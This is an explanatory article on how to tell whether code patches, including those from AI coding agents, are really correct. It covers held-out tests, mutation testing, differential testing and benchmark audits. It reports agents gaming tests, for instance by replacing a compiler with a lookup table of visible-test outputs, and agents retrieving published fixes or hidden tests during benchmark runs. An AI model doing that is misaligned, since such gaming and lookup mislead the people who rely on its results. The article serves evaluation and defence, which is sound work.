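Suppose Patch A's author learns that it fails a held-out test for 2300. The quickest revision is `if year in (1900, 2300)`, which passes the test but is still wrong for 21 years. Because February can have only 28 or 29 days, an author who knows that one answer is wrong also knows the right one. An author who is told only that some test failed can still try likely years until the result changes.

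Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) analysed this problem for statisticians who repeatedly use the same held-out data, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Applied to patches, part of their argument is that *k* bits of feedback can form at most 2^*k* different messages, so they can lead the patch's author to at most 2^*k* different patches. The more patches the feedback can lead to, the more likely it is that at least one would pass by luck.

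Suppose the tester draws held-out tests at random, so that any incorrect patch chosen in advance has at most a 1% chance of passing them all. If the author is told only "pass" or "fail" for the whole set and stops at the first pass, each revision can depend only on the earlier ones having failed. Adding 1% for each attempt then shows that the chance of an incorrect patch passing within ten attempts is at most 10%. If the author instead sees separate results for ten tests, one round has up to 1,024 possible outcomes, each of which could lead to a different revision. Adding 1% for each possible revision can then give a total above 100%, which is no guarantee.

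Held-out tests are also no longer an independent check once a maintainer uses them to choose among finished patches. If an agent submits fifty patches and the maintainer merges the one that passes, the maintainer has used the held-out results to select that patch, even though the agent never saw them.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent's large gains on visible checks did not carry over to a hidden one. The agent revised a method for predicting AI models' benchmark scores, and after each attempt it received the method's error on six known models. Across 34 versions, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers withheld throughout, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

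In Gallego's experiments, 53 searches produced a faster program, but in 16 of them the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting. Nobody had asked the models to cheat. Gallego traced nine of the failures to code tuned for the measured settings, two to wrong answers in code the search never ran, and three to methods that suited only the measured data. The remaining two were harmless, because the hardware allowed no speed-up on the held-out setting.

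Gallego also calculated how many test settings it would take to guarantee the winner's score to within a tenth of the scoring range, with 95% confidence, after a ten-round search. The paper's example has three settings, but the guarantee would take about 530 if the search used only whether each version had beaten the best so far, and about 67,000 if it used full numerical scores.

Yet machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models for eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Agents overfitted seriously when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. In those runs,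 the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Size probably explains most of the difference. These datasets had thousands of validation examples, so one answer revealed almost nothing about any particular example. A patch may have only ten held-out tests, so it seems wise to assume that every reported result leaks information about them.

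### Patches fitted to tests that a model wrote

Bug reports rarely come with a test, so many repair systems have a language model write one from the report and use that test to choose or revise the patch. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examines how far passing such a test can be trusted. The study used 449 SWE-bench tasks and withheld the developers' tests for the fix until the end. The repair and test-writing systems could use the project's existing tests from the start. If a patch failed the model-written test, the model received the test and the error logs and could revise the patch, the test or both, up to 15 times.

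| Model | Stage | Passed the model-written test | Of these, failed the withheld evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision produced 22 more passing patches for each model, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the withheld evaluation. Some of these failures must be due to the difficulty of the tasks, since the first attempts at them had also failed. The benefit was still small. Claude's revisions also broke two correct patches, and the net gain was five solved tasks.

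Ahmed and colleagues then hid the test and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Fewer revised patches passed the test, and most of those that did still failed the withheld evaluation (8 of 14 for Claude and 11 of 16 for GPT-4o). The samples are tiny, but the findings support withholding a test's results as well as its content.

When the team showed the models the developers' own tests for the fix, the failure rate among passing patches dropped to 5.8% for Claude and 11.3% for GPT-4o. This doesn't mean that nearly all the patches were correct, because a patch that passed those tests could fail only by breaking existing behaviour that the project's older tests covered.

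Both models are old, though they did better than earlier repair tools. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) found that only 13.8% to 41.6% of the patches from four such tools passed every test in an independent suite. The suites differ too much for a close comparison.

### What a gap between visible and held-out scores means

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied held-out testing to newer agents and much larger jobs. Their benchmark has 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program from a specification. The reference versions range from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. Visible tests check one feature at a time, and held-out tests mostly combine features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The measure is

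gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Every model's visible score was nearly perfect, but the held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines.

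Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. In one clear case, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

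But Zhao and colleagues report that deliberate exploits like this were rare. Poor design was more common. One database handled each feature in separate pieces of code that could not share information about columns. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues say the gap was not deliberate.

A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision is an even better counterexample. Its developers never used SpecBench's tests, so they cannot have gamed them, yet it scored 97.8% on the visible set and 83.3% on the held-out set. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two, which is the same kind of error as Patch B's on a much larger scale. The large test suite its developers used contained only valid programs.

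*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming, because ordinary mistakes produce the same result. A small gap between the two pass rates can also mislead. On the C compiler task, some programs had a gap of zero because they did not work at all. It is therefore better to report both pass rates and read the failures, as Gallego did. The cause of a failure hardly matters when deciding whether to merge the patch, which is wrong either way, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the same agent's other patches.

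Showing agents more demanding tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. The SQL task has only eleven held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.

### When the agent looks up the fix

Held-out tests cannot detect that an agent copied the correct fix. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use old bugs from public projects, so the fix is usually online and may also be in the project's version history. If an agent found Patch C in either place and submitted it, the patch would pass every fair test because it is correct.

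In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports how often this happened in tests at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model, Composer. An auditing agent read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, without seeing which runs had passed. It judged that Claude had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. Claude usually found the merged change or the corrected file on the web, and less often searched the version history. In one run, it came across a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests.

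Cursor then repeated the benchmark with the history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

Opus 4.8's score dropped much less than the 63% might suggest. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of its original score, and it lost only 14, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. The exact figures deserve some caution because the gaps depend on the prompt, as Jain notes, and blocking the internet also blocks ordinary documentation. In addition, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

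Unlike an overfitted patch, a copied fix may be correct, and a maintainer who only wants the bug gone might merge it. But it doesn't show that its author can fix a new bug, which has no published fix to copy.

Preventing lookups requires controlling everything the agent can reach while it works. SWE-bench builds each task's environment from the project as it stood just before the fix, but an agent can still look up the fix if later changes remain in the stored history. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a training run at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The task environments still contained the full history. SWE-bench has since removed later history from its own environments.

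Cursor's stricter set-up deletes the history before the agent starts, replaces it with a single snapshot and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks network traffic except to approved sites for installing software packages. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes similar precautions, with no network access and no history from after the bug report. Even with these precautions, the environment can contain clues. In one of Cursor's runs, it included a newer version of `jq`, the program under repair. The agent could not reproduce the bug with that version, concluded that somebody had already fixed it, and looked for the fix.

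*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested also searches for answers on problems it has never seen. Isolating the environment is therefore worthwhile even for a private project, where the held-out tests may be the only answers an agent could find.

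## Measuring and strengthening a weak test suite

Tests hidden from the patch's author can still miss bugs. If neither the visible nor the held-out tests include a year divisible by 400, Patch B passes them all. To find out what a suite would miss, a maintainer can record which code the tests run, or plant faults and count how many the tests catch.

### Coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce, so an `if` is fully covered only when the tests make its condition both true and false.

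Low coverage is a clear warning. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a patch for the music server Navidrome that was supposed to store the locations of album artwork in a database. The patch never created the column for them. It passed the benchmark anyway, because the only graded test checked whether a folder scan found the file `cover.jpg`. The tests ran 6.7% of the lines the patch added.

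High coverage is much weaker evidence, because a test can run a line without checking its result. The three February tests run every statement in Patch C and produce both outcomes of its final decision. A suite that called the function for the same three years without asserting anything would have the same coverage and pass any function that didn't crash. GenProg's libtiff tests were nearly this weak, since most checked only the exit code. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found that coverage is not strongly correlated with a suite's ability to detect faults.

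Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. In Patch C, the three tests never make the condition `year % 400 == 0` true, so aviation's stricter coverage rule would require a test that does, such as one for the year 2000. But Patch B lacks that condition, so the same three tests give it full coverage even under the stricter rule.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would catch an error, by making errors on purpose:

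1. Run the suite several times on the unchanged program, and fix or remove any test whose result varies.
2. Make many copies of a version believed to be correct, each with one small fault, such as a missing condition or a changed number. These copies are called mutants.
3. Run the suite on each mutant. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived.
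4. Discard the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every permitted input and so contain no fault.
5. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number that remain. This is the mutation score.
6. For each faulty survivor, find an input where it differs from the original, look up the right answer in the specification and add a test for it.

The table applies this to Patch C, by removing its conditions and halving its numbers.

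| Change to Patch C | Wrong years, 1 to 3000 | Result with the three tests | Test to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `year % 4 == 0` | 2,250 | Killed by 2023 | |
| Remove `year % 100 != 0` | 720 | Killed by 2024 | |
| Remove both century conditions (the original function) | 23 | Killed by 1900 | |
| Remove `year % 400 == 0` (Patch B) | 7 | Survives | 29 for 2000 |
| Change 4 to 2 | 750 | Survives | 28 for 2022 |
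| Change 400 to 200 | 8 | Survives | 28 for 2200 |
| Change 100 to 50 | 0 | Survives, equivalent | |

The suite kills three of the six faulty mutants, a score of 50%. Removing the 400-year clause turns Patch C into Patch B, which survives, so the suite needs a test for 2000. Another survivor is wrong in a quarter of all years but passes because the suite has no even year that is not a multiple of four. The three new tests raise the score to 100%. The test for 2200 also rejects Patch A, although no mutant resembled that patch. These three tests belong in the held-out set.

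Changing 100 to 50 produces an equivalent mutant, one that behaves the same as the original, even though the change looks as harmful as changing 400 to 200. The function reaches that condition only for multiples of four, and any multiple of four that is divisible by 50 is also divisible by 100. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person or a model has to judge the difficult ones.

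The result also depends on which version is mutated. If a reviewer has only Patch B and mutates it in the same way, the surviving mutants reveal the need for a test for 2022 but not for 2000. Adding that one test brings the score to 100%, and Patch B still passes. Mutation therefore works best on a reference patch, and without one the reviewer has to go back to the specification to find missing rules. Lu and colleagues also cite evidence from 2014 that suites that catch more mutants tend to catch more real faults, although the usual kinds of mutant don't represent some real faults.

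### Faults that a single deletion appears to fix

Deleting statements from a program is an easy way to probe its test suite, and it doesn't require a correct version. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, tried this on Defects4J, a widely used collection of 835 real faults from 17 Java projects. They deleted one suspicious statement at a time from each faulty program, up to 300 per fault, and ran the tests.

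They first had to exclude 180 faults, including 126 for which some test gave a different result alone than with the rest of the suite. Another 23 had tests whose results changed from run to run, and one of these looked stable until the researchers had run the checks 13 times. Such tests would also distort a mutation score, which is the reason for the first step of the procedure above.

For 69 of the 655 usable faults, deleting a single statement made every test pass. In ten of these, the developers' fix consisted only of deletions. That leaves 59 faults, or 9.0%, for which the deletion is very likely wrong. In one of them, the program's help text prints the name of an option's argument in angle brackets, and the developers changed the code to skip this when the name is empty. Deleting the statement that prints the name also makes every test pass, because no test checks that the name appears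 when it should.

These faults can make a repair tool look better than it is. The tool jGenProg had repaired 49 of 357 faults (13.7%) in an earlier version of Defects4J. Its success rate fell to 12.0% when Krafczyk and Schmid removed the unusable faults, and to 7.9% when they also removed those whose tests pass after a deletion. More than 59 suites are probably weak, since they tried only single deletions. But they compared the form of the deletions with that of the developers' fixes, not the behaviour, so the deletions for a few of the 59 may be correct.

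### Automatic strengthening

Language models can write many of the missing tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to add tests to two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. They ran the tests on both the reference patches and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the tests and the patches.

One task required Seaborn, a plotting library, to handle missing data when fitting a curve. The original test removed both coordinates of the same points. GPT-4o's test removed only an x value, and a patch from IBM's agent failed with an error. The patch dropped missing values from each column separately, so the columns no longer had the same length.

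UTBoost found 176 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified. Missing tests account for 170 in Lite and 92 in Verified, and log-parsing faults account for 64 and 79, with some overlap. SWE-bench reads each test's name and result from a printed log. One Django test printed its name on one line and a description with the result on the next, so the parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. A test lost this way can fail without affecting the score. Adding tests won't fix this, but comparing the list of tests that should have run with the recorded results will.

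A later paper by the same lead author, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), combined coverage with mutation. GPT-5 wrote tests for each task, then more tests for any relevant code that the first ones did not run. The model then wrote mutants of the reference patch that were wrong but passed the original tests, and wrote further tests to kill the mutants that survived the new tests. One mutant made a mistake much like Patch B's. The task required a file reader to accept the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case, but the mutant accepted only "NO" and "no", the two spellings in the tests.

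The first batch of tests exposed at least one wrongly accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Adding tests for unexecuted code raised that count to 198, and adding mutation testing raised it to 251. Running more of the code therefore helped much less than checking its results more closely.

The final tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

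TestJack, a system that Yao and colleagues introduced in October 2026, writes tests that target weaknesses in the patch under review, whereas UTBoost and SWE-ABS do not target any particular patch. An AI agent splits the task description into requirements, notes which of them the existing tests cover, and looks for requirements that the patch may violate. It then writes a test for each suspected fault and keeps only the tests that the reference patch passes and the patch under review fails. A second agent checks that each test follows from the task description, without using the reference patch to infer what the task requires.

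TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 patches (34.4%) that had passed their tests across five benchmarks, and each rejection comes with a test that anyone can rerun. One rejected patch was for Open Library, an online book catalogue, and had to report how many notes it could not move because of a conflict. The only test had one conflict, so the patch passed even though it always reported 1. A new test with several conflicts exposed the error. Yao and colleagues do not call this deliberate gaming, because the phrase "one failure" also appeared in the task description.

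The rejection rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long tasks from which TestJack examined only 28 patches. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though its tests were written specifically to avoid this problem. The 7.6% is well below SWE-ABS's 19.8% on the same tasks. TestJack examined patches by GPT-5.6-sol, a much newer model than those behind the SWE-ABS patches, so the newer patches may be better. SWE-ABS may also have rejected some correct patches.

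### Tests tied to one implementation

A stricter suite can reject a patch merely for differing from the reference patch. Yu and colleagues inspected the new SWE-ABS tests by hand and found this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks. In one of them, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary data. The reference patch fixed the crash and happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test required at most 42 characters, so it would have rejected a patch that fixed the crash but displayed more.

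The team counted the 2,184 rejected patches after correcting these tests. Excluding the 53 tasks gives a more cautious estimate of 1,683, or 15.2%. The 53 tasks with a bad test make up 10.6% of all tasks. Yu and colleagues call this a false-negative rate, but it doesn't measure the share of correct patches that the suite rejects.

Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. One Django task was to start passing the database password to another program through an environment variable. The SWE-ABS test uses an integer as the password, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it to text. Environment variables must be text, and the reference patch does convert the password, but SWE-ABS's summary of the issue doesn't mention integer passwords.

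Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed from the developers' code, some by changing a different part of the program. Tests that check internal details would probably reject many of those 45.

One way to find overly strict tests is to run the suite on correct alternatives to the reference patch. Equivalent mutants, which ordinary mutation testing discards, can serve as these alternatives. If one fails a test, the test probably depends on details of the reference patch. SWE-ABS uses equivalent mutants to find such tests and has a model loosen them.

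### Measuring false acceptance and false rejection together

A report on a test suite should include both its false acceptances and its false rejections, because a suite that rejects every patch has no false acceptances. Measuring both requires a set of correct patches and a set of incorrect ones. For the February function, the correct set could contain Patch C and a version that calls Python's `calendar.isleap`. The incorrect set could contain the original function, Patches A and B, and the faulty mutants. The patches in each set should differ from one another, and the final measurement should exclude any that were used to write the tests.

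Small sets of patches leave a lot of uncertainty about a suite's error rate. If a suite accepts all 20 independently chosen correct patches, it could still wrongly reject as many as 14% of correct patches in general, at 95% confidence.

Lu and colleagues built SWEPatchTest, a benchmark of 619 tasks and 82,579 patches by coding agents. The official tests had labeled 27,749 of the patches correct and 54,830 incorrect. Twelve combinations of model and agent software each wrote a test suite for every task. Such suites are usually expected to be fail-to-pass, meaning that they fail on the original code and pass once it is fixed. GPT-5.6-sol's suites did this on 59.29% of tasks, but they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.21%, and no other configuration did better.

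That last requirement is strict, since an average task has 133 patches and one mistake is enough to fail. The average error rates are more useful for choosing a suite. The table below applies them to the earlier example of 1,000 candidate patches, 200 of them correct. Runs without a clear result count as errors.

| Model that wrote the tests | False acceptance | False rejection | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches accepted | Chance that an accepted patch is correct |
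|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 11.4% | 49.8% | 100 of 200 | 91 of 800 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 33.2% | 134 of 200 | 113 of 800 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.9% | 23.5% | 153 of 200 | 207 of 800 | 42% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests let through the fewest incorrect patches, but they also reject half of the correct ones. As a result, a patch that passes them is slightly less likely to be correct than one that passes Claude Opus 5's tests. Someone with hundreds of easily generated candidates might not mind losing half of the correct patches. The loss matters much more to a maintainer with a single patch from a volunteer, who should investigate a failure on a model-written test before rejecting the patch.

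The labels in SWEPatchTest come from the official tests, which can themselves be wrong, as OpenAI's audits of similar benchmarks show. In a task for the web server Caddy, the official tests check the order of a list of network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's tests ignored the order, so they accepted a patch labelled incorrect. They also required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests do not, so they rejected a patch labelled correct. Because the issue mentioned neither requirement, only the rejection is clearly the fault of GPT-5.6-sol's tests. Lu and colleagues had removed the tasks that models found easiest, so the error rates may be lower on ordinary work.

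### Deciding whether a new test follows from the requirement

The reference patch includes choices that nobody asked for, so a test is not justified just because the reference patch passes it. Yao and colleagues sort the behaviour behind each new test into four classes. The table adds examples from the February function.

| Class | How to recognise it | February example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
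| Stated | A sentence in the request requires it | 29 for the year 2000 | Reject patches that fail |
| Implied | No sentence requires it, but most models do it anyway | The same answer when called twice | Reject patches that fail |
| Ambiguous | The request may imply it, but most models leave it out | Accepting the year as text, "2024" | Clarify the request |
| Incidental | Only the reference patch suggests it | A helper function named `is_leap_year` | Drop the test |

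TestJack separates behaviour that the task description implies from behaviour it leaves ambiguous by using patches from several models that passed the original tests. A model "skips" a behaviour if most of its passing patches fail the new test. If more than half of the models skip it, TestJack treats the description as ambiguous and does not reject patches for failing that test. Counting models instead of patches prevents one model with many attempts from deciding the result.

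One task for the interface library Textual was ambiguous. It introduced a setting called `is_following_end` for a scrolling log, but the description did not define the setting's value when automatic scrolling was off. The reference patch made it false, and all 30 audited patches made it true. Both readings were reasonable, and one more sentence in the description would have settled the question. The case of Django's integer passwords might well be ambiguous too, since 25 patches failed to convert them.

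Ambiguous tests do the most damage when they run automatically on every patch. TestJack has a cheaper mode that audits a few patches per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, this mode found 72.4% of the patches that the full audit rejected, at 15.4% of the cost. But only 49.2% of the patches that the cheaper mode rejected also failed the full audit, and Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions.

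The majority rule can also let a real error pass, because models may share a misunderstanding or skip work that no test requires. Suppose the request said only "follow the Gregorian calendar", and most models forgot the 400-year exception. Under the rule, the test for 2000 would count as ambiguous, although any calendar reference gives the answer. An outside authority such as a published standard should therefore override a vote.

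A maintainer without patches from different models can show the test's input to someone who has seen neither the patch nor the reference, and ask what the program should do with it and why. If that person can point to a sentence in the request or to an accepted standard, the test belongs in the suite. If not, the maintainer should decide what the program ought to do and write it into the request before rejecting any patch for failing the test.

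## Comparing behaviour when no expected answer is written down

Every test so far has needed someone to supply the right answer. A computer can call the February function with thousands of years in under a second, but without a correct function to compare against, it can't tell which answers are wrong. Testers call the difficulty of getting right answers the oracle problem. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2017) points out that having people judge every result is often too expensive. Checks that don't need a human judge, such as whether the program crashes, catch only some kinds of error.

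Instead of writing down each expected answer, a tester can compare the patched program with something else. The four usual choices each depend on an assumption that can be wrong.

### Four substitutes for a written answer

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and reports where they disagree. If one of them is a trusted reference, such as Patch C, each disagreement points to a possible error in the other. Patch B differs from Patch C in only seven of the 3,000 permitted years, so a random sample of 300 years has about a 50% chance of including one of them. Comparing all 3,000 is simpler. Testing every input isn't possible for a function that accepts any text or file, where only a proof can cover them all.

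Wu and colleagues note a larger difficulty, which is that someone fixing a new bug has no reference patch. A second candidate patch can partly replace it. Patches A and B are both wrong, but never for the same year, so comparing them reveals 29 disagreements. Someone still has to look up the right answers, and the comparison won't reveal mistakes that both patches share.

The old version of the program is always available, and it can serve as the oracle for behaviour that must not change. Many test generators run the old version and record its outputs as the expected answers, which assumes that those outputs were right. Patch B changes the answer for all 30 century years, and the seven changes to years divisible by 400 are errors. A tester who compares the patch with the original function will find these errors, unless the tester also believes that no century year is a leap year and so expects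 all 30 changes.

Patch A passes this comparison because it changes only the answer for 1900, which was wrong, and its remaining errors were already in the original program. Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, make the same distinction between patches that break correct behaviour and patches that fix only part of a fault. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this distinction. A system called UnsatGuided generated tests from faulty programs and gave them to a repair tool. The tool then broke less existing behaviour in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes improved in only two cases and got worse in two others.

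Property-based testing generates inputs and checks whether the outputs satisfy a property that all correct answers share. For example, any 400 consecutive years in the Gregorian calendar contain 97 leap years. Between 1601 and 2000, Patch A produces 99 and Patch B produces 96. Both patches get the total wrong in every 400-year stretch, so testing one random stretch exposes either patch. But the property doesn't determine which years are leap years. A function that puts each leap year one year late would satisfy it, although the existing test for 2024 would catch that error.

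Metamorphic testing checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know what either output should be. For example, the calendar repeats every 400 years, so February should have the same length in any two years that are 400 years apart. Patch A breaks this relation because it returns 28 for 1900 and 29 for 2300. Patch B, the original function and a function that always returns 28 all satisfy it for every such pair of years. These relations are most useful when nobody can easily work out the answer, as with a search, where adding a filter should never produce more results.

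| Compared with | Assumption | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference program (Patch C) | The reference is right | Caught, in 22 years | Caught, in 7 years |
| The old version | The old answer was right and should stay | Missed | Caught, in 7 years |
| A property (97 leap years in 400) | The property is true, and the error breaks it | Caught | Caught |
| A relation (the same length 400 years later) | The relation is true, and the error breaks it | Caught, in 2 pairs of years | Missed |

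### Agents' patches compared with the developers' patches

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used differential testing on 877 patches that three coding agents had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so the team first ran the rest of each project's tests, and 68 patches failed. One patch for Django encoded session data in a form that the existing decoding function could not read.

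The team then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences between an agent's patch and the reference patch:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. It selects up to ten of these functions, preferring those closest to the change.
2. It shows a language model both patches, a selected function and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
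3. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and the projects' own tests had missed 215 of these. Of the 133 patches that ran on a recent enough version of Python, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none. This comparison somewhat overstates PatchDiff's advantage, because technical problems prevented the other two tools from producing any tests for most of those 133 patches.

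Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, trying to create an ordinary point in SymPy gave an error that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This let SymPy create ordinary points, but also points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject.

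One of the undecided patches was for a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Certain figures couldn't be saved because of the drawing canvas attached to them. The agent's patch removed the canvas before saving and left it empty when the figure was loaded again. The developers' patch kept the canvas accessible after loading. The only request in the bug report was for saving to work, so the report didn't establish which behaviour was right.

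Because so many cases are undecided, between 29% and 95% of the sampled patches could be wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all 877 passing patches are incorrect, and that this inflates the agents' success rates by just over six percentage points. Their estimate counts only patches that are certainly wrong, so the true figure could be much higher.

The agents more often did too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from a change the developers had not made, and in only four from a change the agent had left out. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches, so a reviewer with little time could start with any changes that weren't requested.

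### Deciding whether a difference is an error

When two programs behave differently, either one may be at fault, or neither. For two of the four patches that Wang and colleagues judged correct, the difference came from a change in the reference patch that was unrelated to the bug. In the other two, the generated test used an input that the program was never meant to accept.

Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, measured how often such false alarms occur. They generated about 4.5 million tests from developers' fixes to Java programs and ran them on 638 patches from repair tools. Earlier researchers had labelled 257 of these patches correct, but 16 of those behaved differently from the developers' fixes in the tests. Inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and six were false alarms. The false alarms came from inputs that broke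 the program's unstated rules and from imperfections or optimisations in the developers' fixes.

The labels are unreliable because judging a patch by hand is hard. Three repair tools produced the same patch for a charting library. One tool's makers called it correct, another's called it overfitted, and the third's left it as unknown. A panel of outside programmers also judged it overfitted. Ye and colleagues discussed the patch by email with two of the three teams, and everyone in the discussion came to agree that it was correct.

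The following steps settle most differences, or at least show why one can't be settled:

1. Run both versions several times, and discard differences that come and go for reasons unrelated to the patch.
2. Check that the input is permitted. For the year 0, Patch C returns 29, while a more cautious patch might report an error. The specification starts at year 1, so neither is wrong.
3. Find the sentence in the specification that determines the answer, and compare both outputs with it. The reference may be the one that is wrong.
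4. If no sentence applies, look at what the old version did. A patch that changes behaviour users could rely on, when the request gave no reason to, has probably broken something.
5. If the question is still open, ask the maintainer, and record the patch as undecided until there is an answer.
6. Turn each settled difference into an ordinary test with a written answer, so that nobody has to settle it again.

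The fourth step would not have helped with the Matplotlib patch, because the old version could not save those figures at all.

### Automatic checkers for repair tools

Before coding agents existed, researchers built several checkers to filter the patches produced by repair tools such as GenProg. The checkers differ mainly in what they use in place of a written expected answer.

Xin and Reiss's DiffTGen looks for inputs on which the old and patched programs give different outputs, then uses an oracle to decide which output is right. In their experiments, the oracle was the developers' fix. Ye and colleagues compared patches directly with the developers' fixes, and counted a different output, a different error or a timeout as a difference.

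PATCH-SIM, Xiong and colleagues' checker, doesn't need a correct version of the program for comparison. It assumes that a correct patch barely changes how the program runs on passing tests but does change how it runs on failing ones. It also tries new inputs, treating each as passing or failing according to which existing tests it resembles when it runs. In one case, a chart-drawing method crashed when it had no data, and a repair tool stopped the crash by making the method return at once without drawing anything. The tests passed because they checked only for errors. PATCH-SIM can catch such a patch because a test that used to draw a chart no longer runs the drawing code.

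*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) presents Opad, a tool that checks patches for crashes and memory errors, which almost no program should have. Opad makes random changes to valid inputs, a technique called fuzzing. It rejects a patch if the patched program crashes or has more memory errors on some input than the old program did. Comparing with the old program keeps Opad from rejecting a patch for faults that were already there.

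| Checker | Needs the developers' fix | Incorrect patches caught |
|---|---|---|
| DiffTGen | Yes, in the experiments | 39 of 79 (49%) |
| Ye and colleagues' random tests | Yes | 274 of 381 (72%) |
| PATCH-SIM | No | 62 of 110 (56%) |
| Opad | No | 321 of 427 (75%) |

These percentages can't be used to rank the checkers, because each comes from a different set of patches. Opad's 75% is for C programs, where memory errors are common. Xiong and colleagues adapted the idea to Java, which prevents most such errors. Their version caught none of their 110 incorrect patches, and only three when they gave it more inputs.

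PATCH-SIM rejected none of the 29 correct patches in its main test, but it rejected 16 of 194 fixes written by developers. Ten of those 16 hardly changed the program's behaviour on passing tests, but ran different code to reach the same result.

### Weaker results on new kinds of patch

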